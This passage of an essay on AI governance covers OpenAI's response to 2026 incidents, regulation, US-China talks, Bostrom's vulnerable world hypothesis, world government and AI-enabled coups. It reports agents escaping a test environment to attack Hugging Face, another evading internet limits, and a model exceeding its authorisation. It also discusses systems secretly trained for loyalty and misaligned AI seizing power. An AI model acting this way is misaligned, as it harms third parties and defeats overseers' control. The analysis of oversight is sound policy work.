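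OpenAI's rules faced a harder test in July 2026, when AI agents that the company was testing for hacking ability broke out of a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September it announced that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety policy. It began releasing the model two days later, with restrictions on hacking. On 20 September another agent got around limits on its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused more of the work on its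 most capable models. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

The shelved release is the best evidence here that a company's own rules can matter. OpenAI acted before the public had the model, and it gave up a product while its rivals were free to release theirs. It may also have had commercial reasons, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another public failure could have brought stricter laws. The pauses are weaker evidence because they came after the attack, applied to only one company, and lasted only as long as that company chose.

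### Which laws are in force?

Several governments have turned promises like these into law, though some of the laws have not taken effect. The table shows the status of each law in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, enforceable by the European Commission since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
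| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| China's measures on generative AI | Binding since August 2023 | Security assessment and registration before launching some public services |

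The European Commission has the strongest powers of any Western regulator. It can demand information, evaluate a model and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is too little to change such a company's decisions unless it commits many violations or the publicity is damaging.

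The Commission got these powers about three weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face. Having them earlier might not have helped, because the attack happened during a test, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A law that applies mainly at release will miss dangers that arise inside the laboratory, and those dangers become more important as developers give their unreleased models more freedom to act.

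Competition has also affected the European timetable. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards were late. The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for existential risk.

California's law requires large developers to write their own safety frameworks and lets the state fine them for breaking those frameworks. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but only until the developer changes it. A developer that weakens its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so rewriting a policy as Anthropic did would be legal if the company explained the change. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, since each promise exposes them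 to possible fines.

The incident reports may also leave out smaller failures, which the argument for error correction depends on learning from. California defines a critical incident mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic harm, so it is doubtful whether a developer would have to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

New York's law will require faster reporting than California's, and Illinois has passed a law on audits of frontier developers. Audits could provide an important outside check on companies, which otherwise judge for themselves whether they have kept their promises. The value of audits will depend on how much the auditors can see and on whether a developer can replace an auditor it dislikes.

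President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised something similar in the White House accord. The accord came after the July attack, and no court can enforce it. A company that signed and then skipped its audit would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That could deter companies that want government contracts, but it depends on one president's continued interest.

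### Is China stricter?

These cases all come from democracies, so they can't show whether an autocracy would have done better. China has regulated AI earlier and more directly than the United States. Since 2023 it has required a security assessment and registration before a company launches a public AI service that could influence public opinion. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey written mainly by researchers in Beijing, lists later Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content, on human-like companions and on AI agents.

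Chinese companies respond to the country's AI rules. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents because of the rules on AI companions. China compares well on timing and enforcement with the United States, where Congress has still not passed a general law on frontier AI.

A government can regulate AI strictly while doing little about existential risk. China's rules mostly concern what AI tells the public and how it affects users, so a chatbot could avoid every forbidden political subject and still help someone make a pathogen. The 2023 measures also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so, like the European law, they leave out much internal testing.

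Prominent Chinese advisers also don't want the state to slow development. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published new calls for caution, and Chinese experts rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong soon afterwards, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that development matters more than anything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University accepted that AI has already begun to help improve itself, but he also opposed a slowdown.

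Aviation is an attractive model because it has become much safer without becoming slower. But it did so by investigating thousands of accidents and near misses, and no single crash could have ended the industry, let alone humanity. Gong's proposal would work well for AI if the first serious failures are survivable.

Democracies also differ a good deal from one another. World Internet Conference researchers note that South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, while Japan's law is meant to promote AI. Britain relies heavily on its AI Security Institute, which has evaluated more than 30 frontier systems. As with Covid, regime type predicts little. It may affect which dangers a government regulates first, since China's rulers care most about threats to public order. But neither China nor the United States has tried to slow its own leading developers.

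### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Each government has reason not to slow AI development because the other might continue. An agreement between them could change this by committing both to slow down, which no national law can do.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. A few days later, after Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

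It is not clear whether the first meeting of the US-China AI dialogue took place. In October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman who was asked for a date referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (华尔街见闻). In November, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site) reported that the two sides had settled on the 27th. Neither side seems to have confirmed afterwards that the meeting went ahead.

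Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen the week before. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is potentially important, since the false alarm of 1983 ended safely partly because Petrov could doubt his computers. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves every recommendation from a machine in two seconds is "involved" but gives little protection.

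The incident channel is also mostly a plan. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also wanted a direct way for them to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

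If an American company's agents escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. A quick call over such a channel could prevent retaliation. But Washington can only pass on what the developer knows. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Had the target been Chinese, Washington could not have explained the attack to Beijing during that week, even with a hotline. The channel therefore needs domestic rules that make developers monitor their agents and tell the government quickly when something goes wrong.

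The United States and China are still competing over AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold the technology back. The United States also added restrictions on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent saw no contradiction, and there may not be one, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they installed their hotline in 1963. A hotline can make a race less likely to end in war by mistake, but it does nothing about an AI system that is dangerous to everyone, whoever builds it.

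In July 2026 the United Nations held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. These forums may eventually produce shared standards, but they have no power to inspect AI laboratories.

### How prepared are governments?

The World Internet Conference's survey, published in November 2026, tries to measure how ready governments are for the risks of frontier AI. It covers 24 countries, from the United States and China to Egypt and Ethiopia, and leaves out military AI. Researchers used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether a law requires developers to report incidents. From the answers, they graded each country S (the best), A, B, C or D on 22 indicators. They treat an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

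The table shows, for each of six areas, how often countries reached one of these two grades and which arrangements were most and least common.

| Area | Grades of S or A | Most common | Least common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources and ability to implement rules (7) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Spotting and tracking risks (16) | Registering AI systems and auditing their activity (6) |
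| International coordination | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Sharing warnings and holding joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about 8) | Governing data, supply chains and open models (5) |

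Across all 22 indicators, this comes to about 39%. Governments have made more progress with standards and meetings than with controls that could stop a dangerous system. Only five of the 24 have stable arrangements for limiting what a deployed AI system may do, and only six for reporting incidents.

Even these figures may overstate how prepared governments are. A country can earn an A for its laws if its government has submitted an AI bill to the legislature and a regulator has held one meeting about a specific AI product, though neither step limits what a developer may do. But researchers answered "no" whenever they found no public evidence, so the grades may understate the preparedness of a government that works in secret. France, Germany and Italy, the three EU members in the sample, all get credit for the same European laws.

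Averages across countries matter less here than they would for road safety, because most of the 24 countries have no frontier AI company. An excellent law in Thailand would do little to restrain a laboratory in California. The survey doesn't combine its grades into a score or ranking for each country. It finds that richer countries are generally better prepared, but doesn't compare democracies with autocracies. It covers events only up to the end of August 2026, so it leaves out the later White House accord and US–China dialogue. The survey is most useful for showing which kinds of rules governments find easy to make.

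### Did any of this make a catastrophe less likely?

An optimist can point to decisions that went against developers' commercial interests. OpenAI held back a finished model, and Chinese companies withdrew popular features. Frontier developers in California now risk a fine for breaking safety promises that were once voluntary. Hardly any of these rules existed at the start of 2023, so institutions have changed quickly by the standards of arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first nuclear weapons were built.

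A pessimist can reply that most of the new measures followed an event that they should have prevented, and that the technology kept advancing. World Internet Conference researchers describe steady gains in the abilities of frontier models over the past year. One company went without one kind of training for two weeks, which is about 4% of a year. VOA reported that in late November Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, was still asking how many more warnings from scientists her colleagues would need. She wants them to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but there is little sign that they will.

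Both accounts can be true. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) ties the danger partly to the gap between what AI systems can do and how well people can control them. Control can improve every year while the gap widens, if capabilities improve faster. The paper adds that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because safeguards may have started with a margin to spare. OpenAI's safeguards had no such margin in July 2026.

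Nearly all the frontier AI measures of 2025 and 2026 try to make superintelligence less dangerous if someone builds it, through testing, reporting and limits on release, while hardly any make it less likely to be built. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that catastrophe is almost certain whoever builds it, testing, reporting and release limits can lower the total risk only slightly.

So the record counts against the strongest form of the influence claim, that rules leave developers' behaviour mostly unchanged. But because no major government has tried to limit the pace of its own developers by law, the last two years can't refute a weaker form, that institutions can change how carefully companies build superintelligence but not whether they build it. The main binding measures aimed at pace are American restrictions on chips, which the United States uses to slow China down so that American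 companies can stay ahead.

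## Could the power needed to prevent catastrophe become a catastrophe itself?

If a single misuse of some technology could devastate civilisation, a government would have to stop everyone who might misuse it. No existing rule on frontier AI could stop every laboratory in the world. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what stopping everyone would require. Some of his critics think a government with that much power would be the greater danger.

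### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, which stand for beneficial inventions, and some have been grey, which stand for inventions with mixed or moderately harmful effects. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

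Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines that making a nuclear bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but some of the students it shut out would have guessed the reason. It might not have found the political will to confiscate glass and batteries until bombs had destroyed several cities.

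The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't police their territory well enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it.
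- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might protect the world |
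|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Near-perfect policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to do enormous harm | Whoever launches nuclear weapons first escapes retaliation | A global authority that states must obey |
| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight harm | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | A global authority, sometimes with closer policing |
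| 0 | An invention has a hidden danger | A physics experiment turns the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution, if less careful rivals don't go ahead anyway |

He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He sets the bar this low because people might reasonably accept intrusive policing to prevent such a disaster. The difference between such a disaster and a permanent tyranny is important for the long-run future, though, because humanity could recover from losing 15% of its people but, by definition, not from the tyranny.

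### Why Bostrom turns to surveillance

Bostrom first considers milder remedies. Stopping all technological development would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate for ever. Slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones could allow more time to develop defences, but some dangers may have no adequate defence however long people wait.

Changing people's motives would also do little to prevent easy mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would cut this risk by only 5 or 10%. Halving it would help only if the number of attackers needed fell between the new total and the old one, and nobody knows how many are needed. One would be enough if the weapon could kill everyone, but it might take hundreds if each attacker could destroy only a city.

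The same reasoning explains why Bostrom requires such effective policing. His estimate fits a case in which the number of attackers required could fall anywhere in a range spanning three to six orders of magnitude. Police who stopped nine in ten attackers would then remove only a sixth to a third of the risk. A fairly good surveillance system could therefore create much of the danger of tyranny while providing little safety.

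Bostrom illustrates near-perfect policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software analyses the recordings in real time. If it detects something suspicious, an officer watches the video and can send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

Even this would fail if one country refused to take part, because a pathogen made there could spread everywhere. Bostrom compares a state that refused because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He therefore thinks some dangers would require a global authority as well as domestic surveillance. For the purposes of his hypothesis, that authority could be a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency.

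If the hypothesis holds for existential catastrophes as well as lesser ones, humanity's survival depends on building institutions that can control the dangerous technology in time. The influence claim, that differences between institutions hardly change the chance of catastrophe, would then be false. But this wouldn't show that liberal democracy is safer, because a dictatorship with effective surveillance could pass Bostrom's test even if a democracy that respected its citizens' privacy failed it.

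Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that if the wrong people captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He emphasises that he has given one reason in favour of these powers, that its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is, and that he hasn't weighed it against opposing reasons.

Waiting until a black ball appears could leave too little time to respond. Countries can take decades to negotiate a treaty, while a popular blogger could explain how to misuse a new biological discovery within days of its publication. One compromise is to build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to switch the rest on. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might pre-empt a worse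 one begun in a panic.

### Caplan's fear of a world without rivals

*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) considers whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control every part of its subjects' lives, could take over the world and keep it. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote it as a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited.

The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" survived for less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet Union and China both became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He thinks this may have been an accident. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new generation of leaders is as committed as the one before, and contact with freer and richer countries tends to demoralise them. A regime that prevented this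 contact would fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could stagnate without anyone conquering it, and its future leaders would have no better society to envy. This is why Caplan regards any move towards world government as the great political danger. (The great technological danger, in his view, is anything that helps a regime to solve the problem of succession.)

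Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall during that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that the figures involve guesswork, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how heavily he relies on rival states to prevent lasting tyranny.

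The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people could not escape a bad world government by moving abroad, and that voters would know even less about its policies than they do about their own country's. But a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, whose author also opposes world government, puts the chance that one would become totalitarian within a century or two far below 50%.

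Caplan's conclusion depends partly on his belief that most other risks are small. On Econlib (2008), he wrote that nuclear war was the only other threat in the book that gave him pause, and that the rest, including AI, might be no more dangerous to his readers than air travel. Anyone who agrees will see little benefit in a world government, but someone who accepts Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk this century will see much more, and could believe everything Caplan says about tyranny and still choose unification.

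Caplan also argues that inaction is underrated, because countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich anyway. Economic growth reduced their poverty, but it is less clear what would remove the danger of an engineered pathogen if governments did nothing.

### Would a world government make people safer?

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that free societies could invent technologies that counter catastrophic ones, and that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall.

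He points out that a government can have the power to solve a problem and choose not to. Many states could tax pollution within their own borders but subsidise fossil fuels instead, because the industries that benefit are better organised than the people who pay. A world government would face the same lobbying, and each person would have even less reason to object because the cost would be spread over billions more people.

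A world government would also want dangerous technology for itself. To disarm every country and keep it disarmed, the government might need its own nuclear arsenal, an option Bostrom mentions. To watch everyone, it would need an AI system that received video of nearly all human activity and could alert armed police. Tabarrok thinks this system, if misaligned, would be about the most dangerous one anybody could build. A government afraid of losing power might also suppress inventions that could enrich its opponents, including some that would have protected people.

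His alternative is rapid and widespread invention. Cheap vaccines could protect people against engineered diseases without a camera in every home. Suppose an urn contains ten balls, one representing a danger and another its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the danger has a 50% chance of coming out before the antidote. If they draw two at a time, the danger and antidote have a one in nine chance of coming out together, which lowers the chance that the danger comes first to 44%.

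This argument assumes that every danger has an antidote and that people can use it as soon as they find it. The first assumption may be false, as Bostrom warns, and the second is often false. A vaccine, for example, protects people only after it is made and given to them, and inventing vaccines faster would not necessarily speed up either step. Tabarrok's doubts about a world government's motives are more convincing, because they depend only on its leaders behaving like those of existing states.

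A commenter on Tabarrok's essay objected that it presents the Panopticon as Bostrom's plan, although Bostrom discusses its dangers and doesn't recommend it overall. The objection is fair, but Tabarrok's argument still applies to the more modest claim that such powers would protect civilisation. Tabarrok accepts that narrower international controls, such as those on nuclear weapons, can help.

### The break-even point

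A simple calculation shows how much risk of tyranny would be worth accepting. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival without a new system of control and a 90% chance with it. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the system is worth having only if its chance of becoming tyrannical is below about 11%, since 89% of 90% is about 80%. If a tyranny would preserve half the value of a free future, the break-even point rises to 22%. If a tyranny would be as bad as a free future is good, the break-even point falls to 5.6%.

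Suppose, using Caplan's figures, that the chance of permanent tyranny over a thousand years, given that humanity survives, is 0.1% if countries stay independent and 25% if they unite. Suppose also that tyranny is as bad as extinction. The middle column of figures shows how high existential risk from other causes would have to be, per century, for a world government to break even. The other columns replace Caplan's 25% with 5% and 50%.

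| Share of the other risks that the government removes | 5% chance of tyranny | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 4.8% | 22.5% | 42% |
| Half | 1.0% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.6% | 3.1% | 7.4% |

If the risk stayed at one in six per century, a world government that halved it would raise the chance of a free future after a thousand years from 16% to 31%, even with a 25% chance of tyranny. If the risk were only 1% per century, the same government would lower that chance from 90% to 71%. So people can agree about how dangerous a world government would be but disagree about whether to create one, because they disagree about how dangerous pathogens and AI are.

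The risk of tyranny worth accepting also depends on how long the danger lasts. If the risk of catastrophe were one in six this century and then disappeared, halving it would justify accepting only about a 9% chance of permanent tyranny. The time of perils hypothesis makes surviving this century more valuable, but it weakens the case for a permanent authority, which could still become tyrannical after the danger had passed. A temporary authority would be better if people could be sure of removing it.

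If Tabarrok is right that a world government would make other catastrophes more likely, then a world government would increase both risks, so there would be no break-even point. The table includes only existential catastrophes. If the Panopticon mainly prevented disasters from which humanity would have recovered, it would do much less for the long-run future than Bostrom's definition of devastation might suggest.

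### Seizing a state with AI

Advanced AI might let a would-be tyrant seize power without a world government, or even many supporters. Coup leaders have always needed others to obey them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners failed to take power partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that AI could remove this protection by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

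They name three ways in which this could happen:

- A leader could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him rather than to the law. A president with an army of obedient drones would not have to worry about mutiny.
- Someone who controls an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve him. If those systems helped to build the next generation, they could pass on the loyalty, and a government might put them in charge of weapons without knowing about it.
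- A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan a coup, hack their opponents or design new weapons.

The plotters could be generals, the head of an AI company or an elected leader who dismantles the constitution piece by piece. This is a problem for the view that democracies are safe from permanent tyranny, because the most advanced AI companies are in a democracy.

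Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to agree on rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, even when the request comes from inside the company that developed them. Outside experts would test the systems for secret loyalties. Military AI would have to obey the law, and no single official would control enough of it to overthrow the government. Several independent bodies would share access to the strongest systems, and each developer would tell these bodies what its systems can do and how it is using them.

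Like the separation of powers, which they resemble, these checks work only if someone can enforce them against the people they are meant to restrain. A president who already controls the army and the regulator may ignore them. It may also be hard to design an AI system that refuses unlawful orders, because in a constitutional crisis both sides usually claim that the law supports them. The checks therefore need to be in place before armies depend on AI. The European and Californian laws are a limited start, since they focus on accidents and misuse rather than on who commands the systems.

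Wider access could also make the catastrophes Bostrom fears harder to prevent. A model that can design pathogens would make a chief executive dangerously powerful if only one company had it, but giving everyone access would include what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Sharing it among a few courts, legislative committees and independent evaluators is more sensible than either extreme. A single merged AI project would likewise need supervision by several governments to avoid concentrating power.

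Preventing coups might also reduce the risk from misaligned AI. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that plotters would have to trust their AI systems with enormous power and couldn't easily use people to supervise them, so a misaligned system could take power from the plotters. If this is right, the need for many people to cooperate before anyone can use force protects against both coups and misaligned AI.

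### Can countries restrain weapons without a world state?

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from 80,000 Hours, warns that the monitoring and enforcement needed to prevent the misuse of technology could centralise power, which a totalitarian movement might then capture. It doesn't treat this as particularly likely. Some writers have tried to design controls that would make it even less likely.

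In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are insecure both when nobody restrains violence and when one ruler controls all of it. In his view, nuclear weapons make anarchy between states intolerable, but a world state with a monopoly on them could be as bad. He also thinks nuclear weapons make individual states more despotic, because the decision to use them has to be made within minutes and so falls to one person.

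Deudney proposes that states restrain one another. Each would accept deep cuts in its arsenal, slower launch procedures and inspections, so that no government could quickly start a nuclear war and no central authority would take over the weapons. His historical model is the United States before the Civil War, where the states kept their own militias and the federal government was too weak to dominate them. This arrangement protected the states from foreign powers and kept them from fighting each other for about seventy years.

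It ended in a war that killed more than 600,000 people, so it's a worrying model for nuclear powers. A system in which everyone can block everyone else may also be too slow to stop a violator. But Caplan's argument applies much less to this kind of system than to a world state, because independent countries would remain as examples and refuges. And unlike a world state, it would require governments to give up only the ability to fight one kind of war.

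Bostrom proposes something similar for surveillance. Under what he calls "structured transparency", several independent bodies would have to consent before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would see only the information they needed.

The number of bodies that have to agree makes a large difference. Suppose five bodies hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of falling under a tyrant's control and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency. With a single keyholder, the chance of abuse and the chance of failing to act in an emergency would each be 10%. If all five had to agree, the chance of abuse would be 0.001%, but the system would fail to act in 41% of emergencies. If three of the five were enough, both chances would be about 0.9%.

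The calculation assumes that the bodies fail independently. But a party that controls the legislature may also choose the judges and the head of the police, and a tyrant who captures one keyholder can threaten the rest. Keyholders in rival countries would be harder to capture together, but they'd be more likely to refuse in an emergency because they distrust each other.

### Who should decide which risks to take?

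Even well-divided powers could serve the wrong ends if a small group decides which dangers justify using them. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the study of existential risk has relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach", which treats failure to reach a vast, technologically advanced future as a catastrophe. Few people hold this view, and those who do are unrepresentative of the humanity they want to protect. Cremer and Kemp worry that this approach could justify extreme measures, including the surveillance that Bostrom discusses.

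They want researchers to separate the study of extinction from this vision of the future, and to include people with other values. They also want the public to have real influence over policy, for example through citizens' assemblies. Everyone would suffer from a catastrophe and have to live under the measures against it, so a few philosophers and technology companies shouldn't choose for them.

One reply is that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on utopian values, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on it than governments do. That analysis supports better pandemic plans, but it doesn't justify mass surveillance. The most extreme measures are much harder to defend without the enormous value that Bostrom places on future generations, so Cremer and Kemp's criticism is most relevant to those measures.

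Porter and Gibbons's doubts about voters' knowledge are more troublesome. A citizens' assembly could hear from experts, but some of the facts may be too dangerous to share. Szilard would have faced the same problem with an assembly as with his fellow physicists, because its members could not have judged his warning without learning how to make the bomb.

Voters could also create the tyranny that democratic control is supposed to prevent. Bostrom expects that if easily made nuclear weapons destroyed a few major cities, most people would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

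This is a good reason for the public to set the limits beforehand. An assembly doesn't need to know how to make a pathogen to decide how long emergency powers should last, which courts can review them and who can switch off the cameras. A legislature could make the powers lapse every six months unless a majority voted to renew them. A government determined to keep the powers might still ignore the deadline, and people would then have to rely on soldiers and officials willing to disobey.

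## Do political institutions last long enough to shape the far future?

Limits on emergency powers protect people only while the courts and legislatures that enforce them survive. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and estimate that about half last no longer than 19 years.

An institution can still have effects after it disappears, as Roman law did. According to the durability claim, those effects fade too. If they halve every 200 years, about 3% will remain after a thousand years and less than one part in a million billion after ten thousand.

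### Does competition choose the institutions?

A stronger version of the claim adds that competition replaces whatever institutions a country starts with. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the label to dismiss opponents, but in 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of the idea based on what he called military–economic adaptationism. In his account, a state that fails to adopt its rivals' technology, or the institutions needed to use it well, becomes poorer and weaker than those rivals, and its leaders have to copy them or risk defeat. This competition pushes societies across a continent along much the same path over several centuries, even though people may have a lot of freedom to choose in one town or one decade.

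Japan fits this account well. The United States used warships to press it into opening its ports in 1854, and within about twenty years a new Japanese government had abolished the feudal domains and introduced conscription. Poland–Lithuania adapted too late. A single member of its parliament could block legislation, its army stayed small, and by 1795 its neighbours had taken all of its territory. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue more generally that competition between states makes leaders keener to speed up technology adoption, because they fear attack or coercion. But a country can adopt a technology without copying the institutions of the country that invented it.

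Competition therefore narrows the range of institutions that can survive, but not to a single one. The United States and the Soviet Union both built nuclear weapons, rockets and heavy industry, and they competed for more than forty years before the Soviet system failed. Competition also requires more than one state, which is why Caplan worries about world government. Even among separate countries, competition would do much less to remove bad governments if defence became so easy that no rival could threaten them.

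Even if Dafoe's mechanism is right, far-future institutions could be wonderful or terrible for the people who live under them. But people today could do little to influence which by choosing one constitution over another, unless their choice changed the competition itself.

### Is democracy a passing phase?

In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), the researcher Ben Garfinkel estimates that if people and states still exist in a thousand years, there is about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in a proper democracy than today. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Trends that have lasted a couple of centuries often reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece did, and so did witch-hunting in Europe, which took off in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth.

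One commenter wanted to stay closer to even odds until someone had counted how many two-century trends reversed and how many continued. The objection is fair, since neither the spread of Christianity and Islam nor the rise of the state has reversed.

Garfinkel's economic argument is more worrying than his historical one. He borrows it from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain democracy partly by what elites stand to lose. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, who could divide up an estate without reducing its harvest much. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is hard to divide, and they gained from educated workers. Refusing people the vote was also riskier for them, because those people could strike, riot in the cities or resist conscription.

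If machines did all the work, a strike would not hurt the elites, and automated police could put down a protest. People living on welfare payments might also demand a much larger share of wealth that nobody had visibly earned. Elites would then have more reason to end democracy and would face less risk in doing so.

Garfinkel accepts that the theory leaves out culture and fails to explain many historical cases. It is also better at explaining why elites first grant the vote than at predicting whether they could take it back. To do that, they would have to overcome courts, parties and habits that did not exist when they granted it. But if he is even partly right, a democracy could decay without any change to its constitution, because its citizens had lost the means to defend it.

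### How long have the effects of institutions lasted?

Some economists have reported that institutions had effects lasting for centuries. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) studied 64 former European colonies. They argue that Europeans who could settle safely in a colony built institutions that protected property, because they meant to live under them. Where malaria and yellow fever killed the settlers, Europeans mostly set up governments to extract wealth. Later governments inherited both kinds of institutions.

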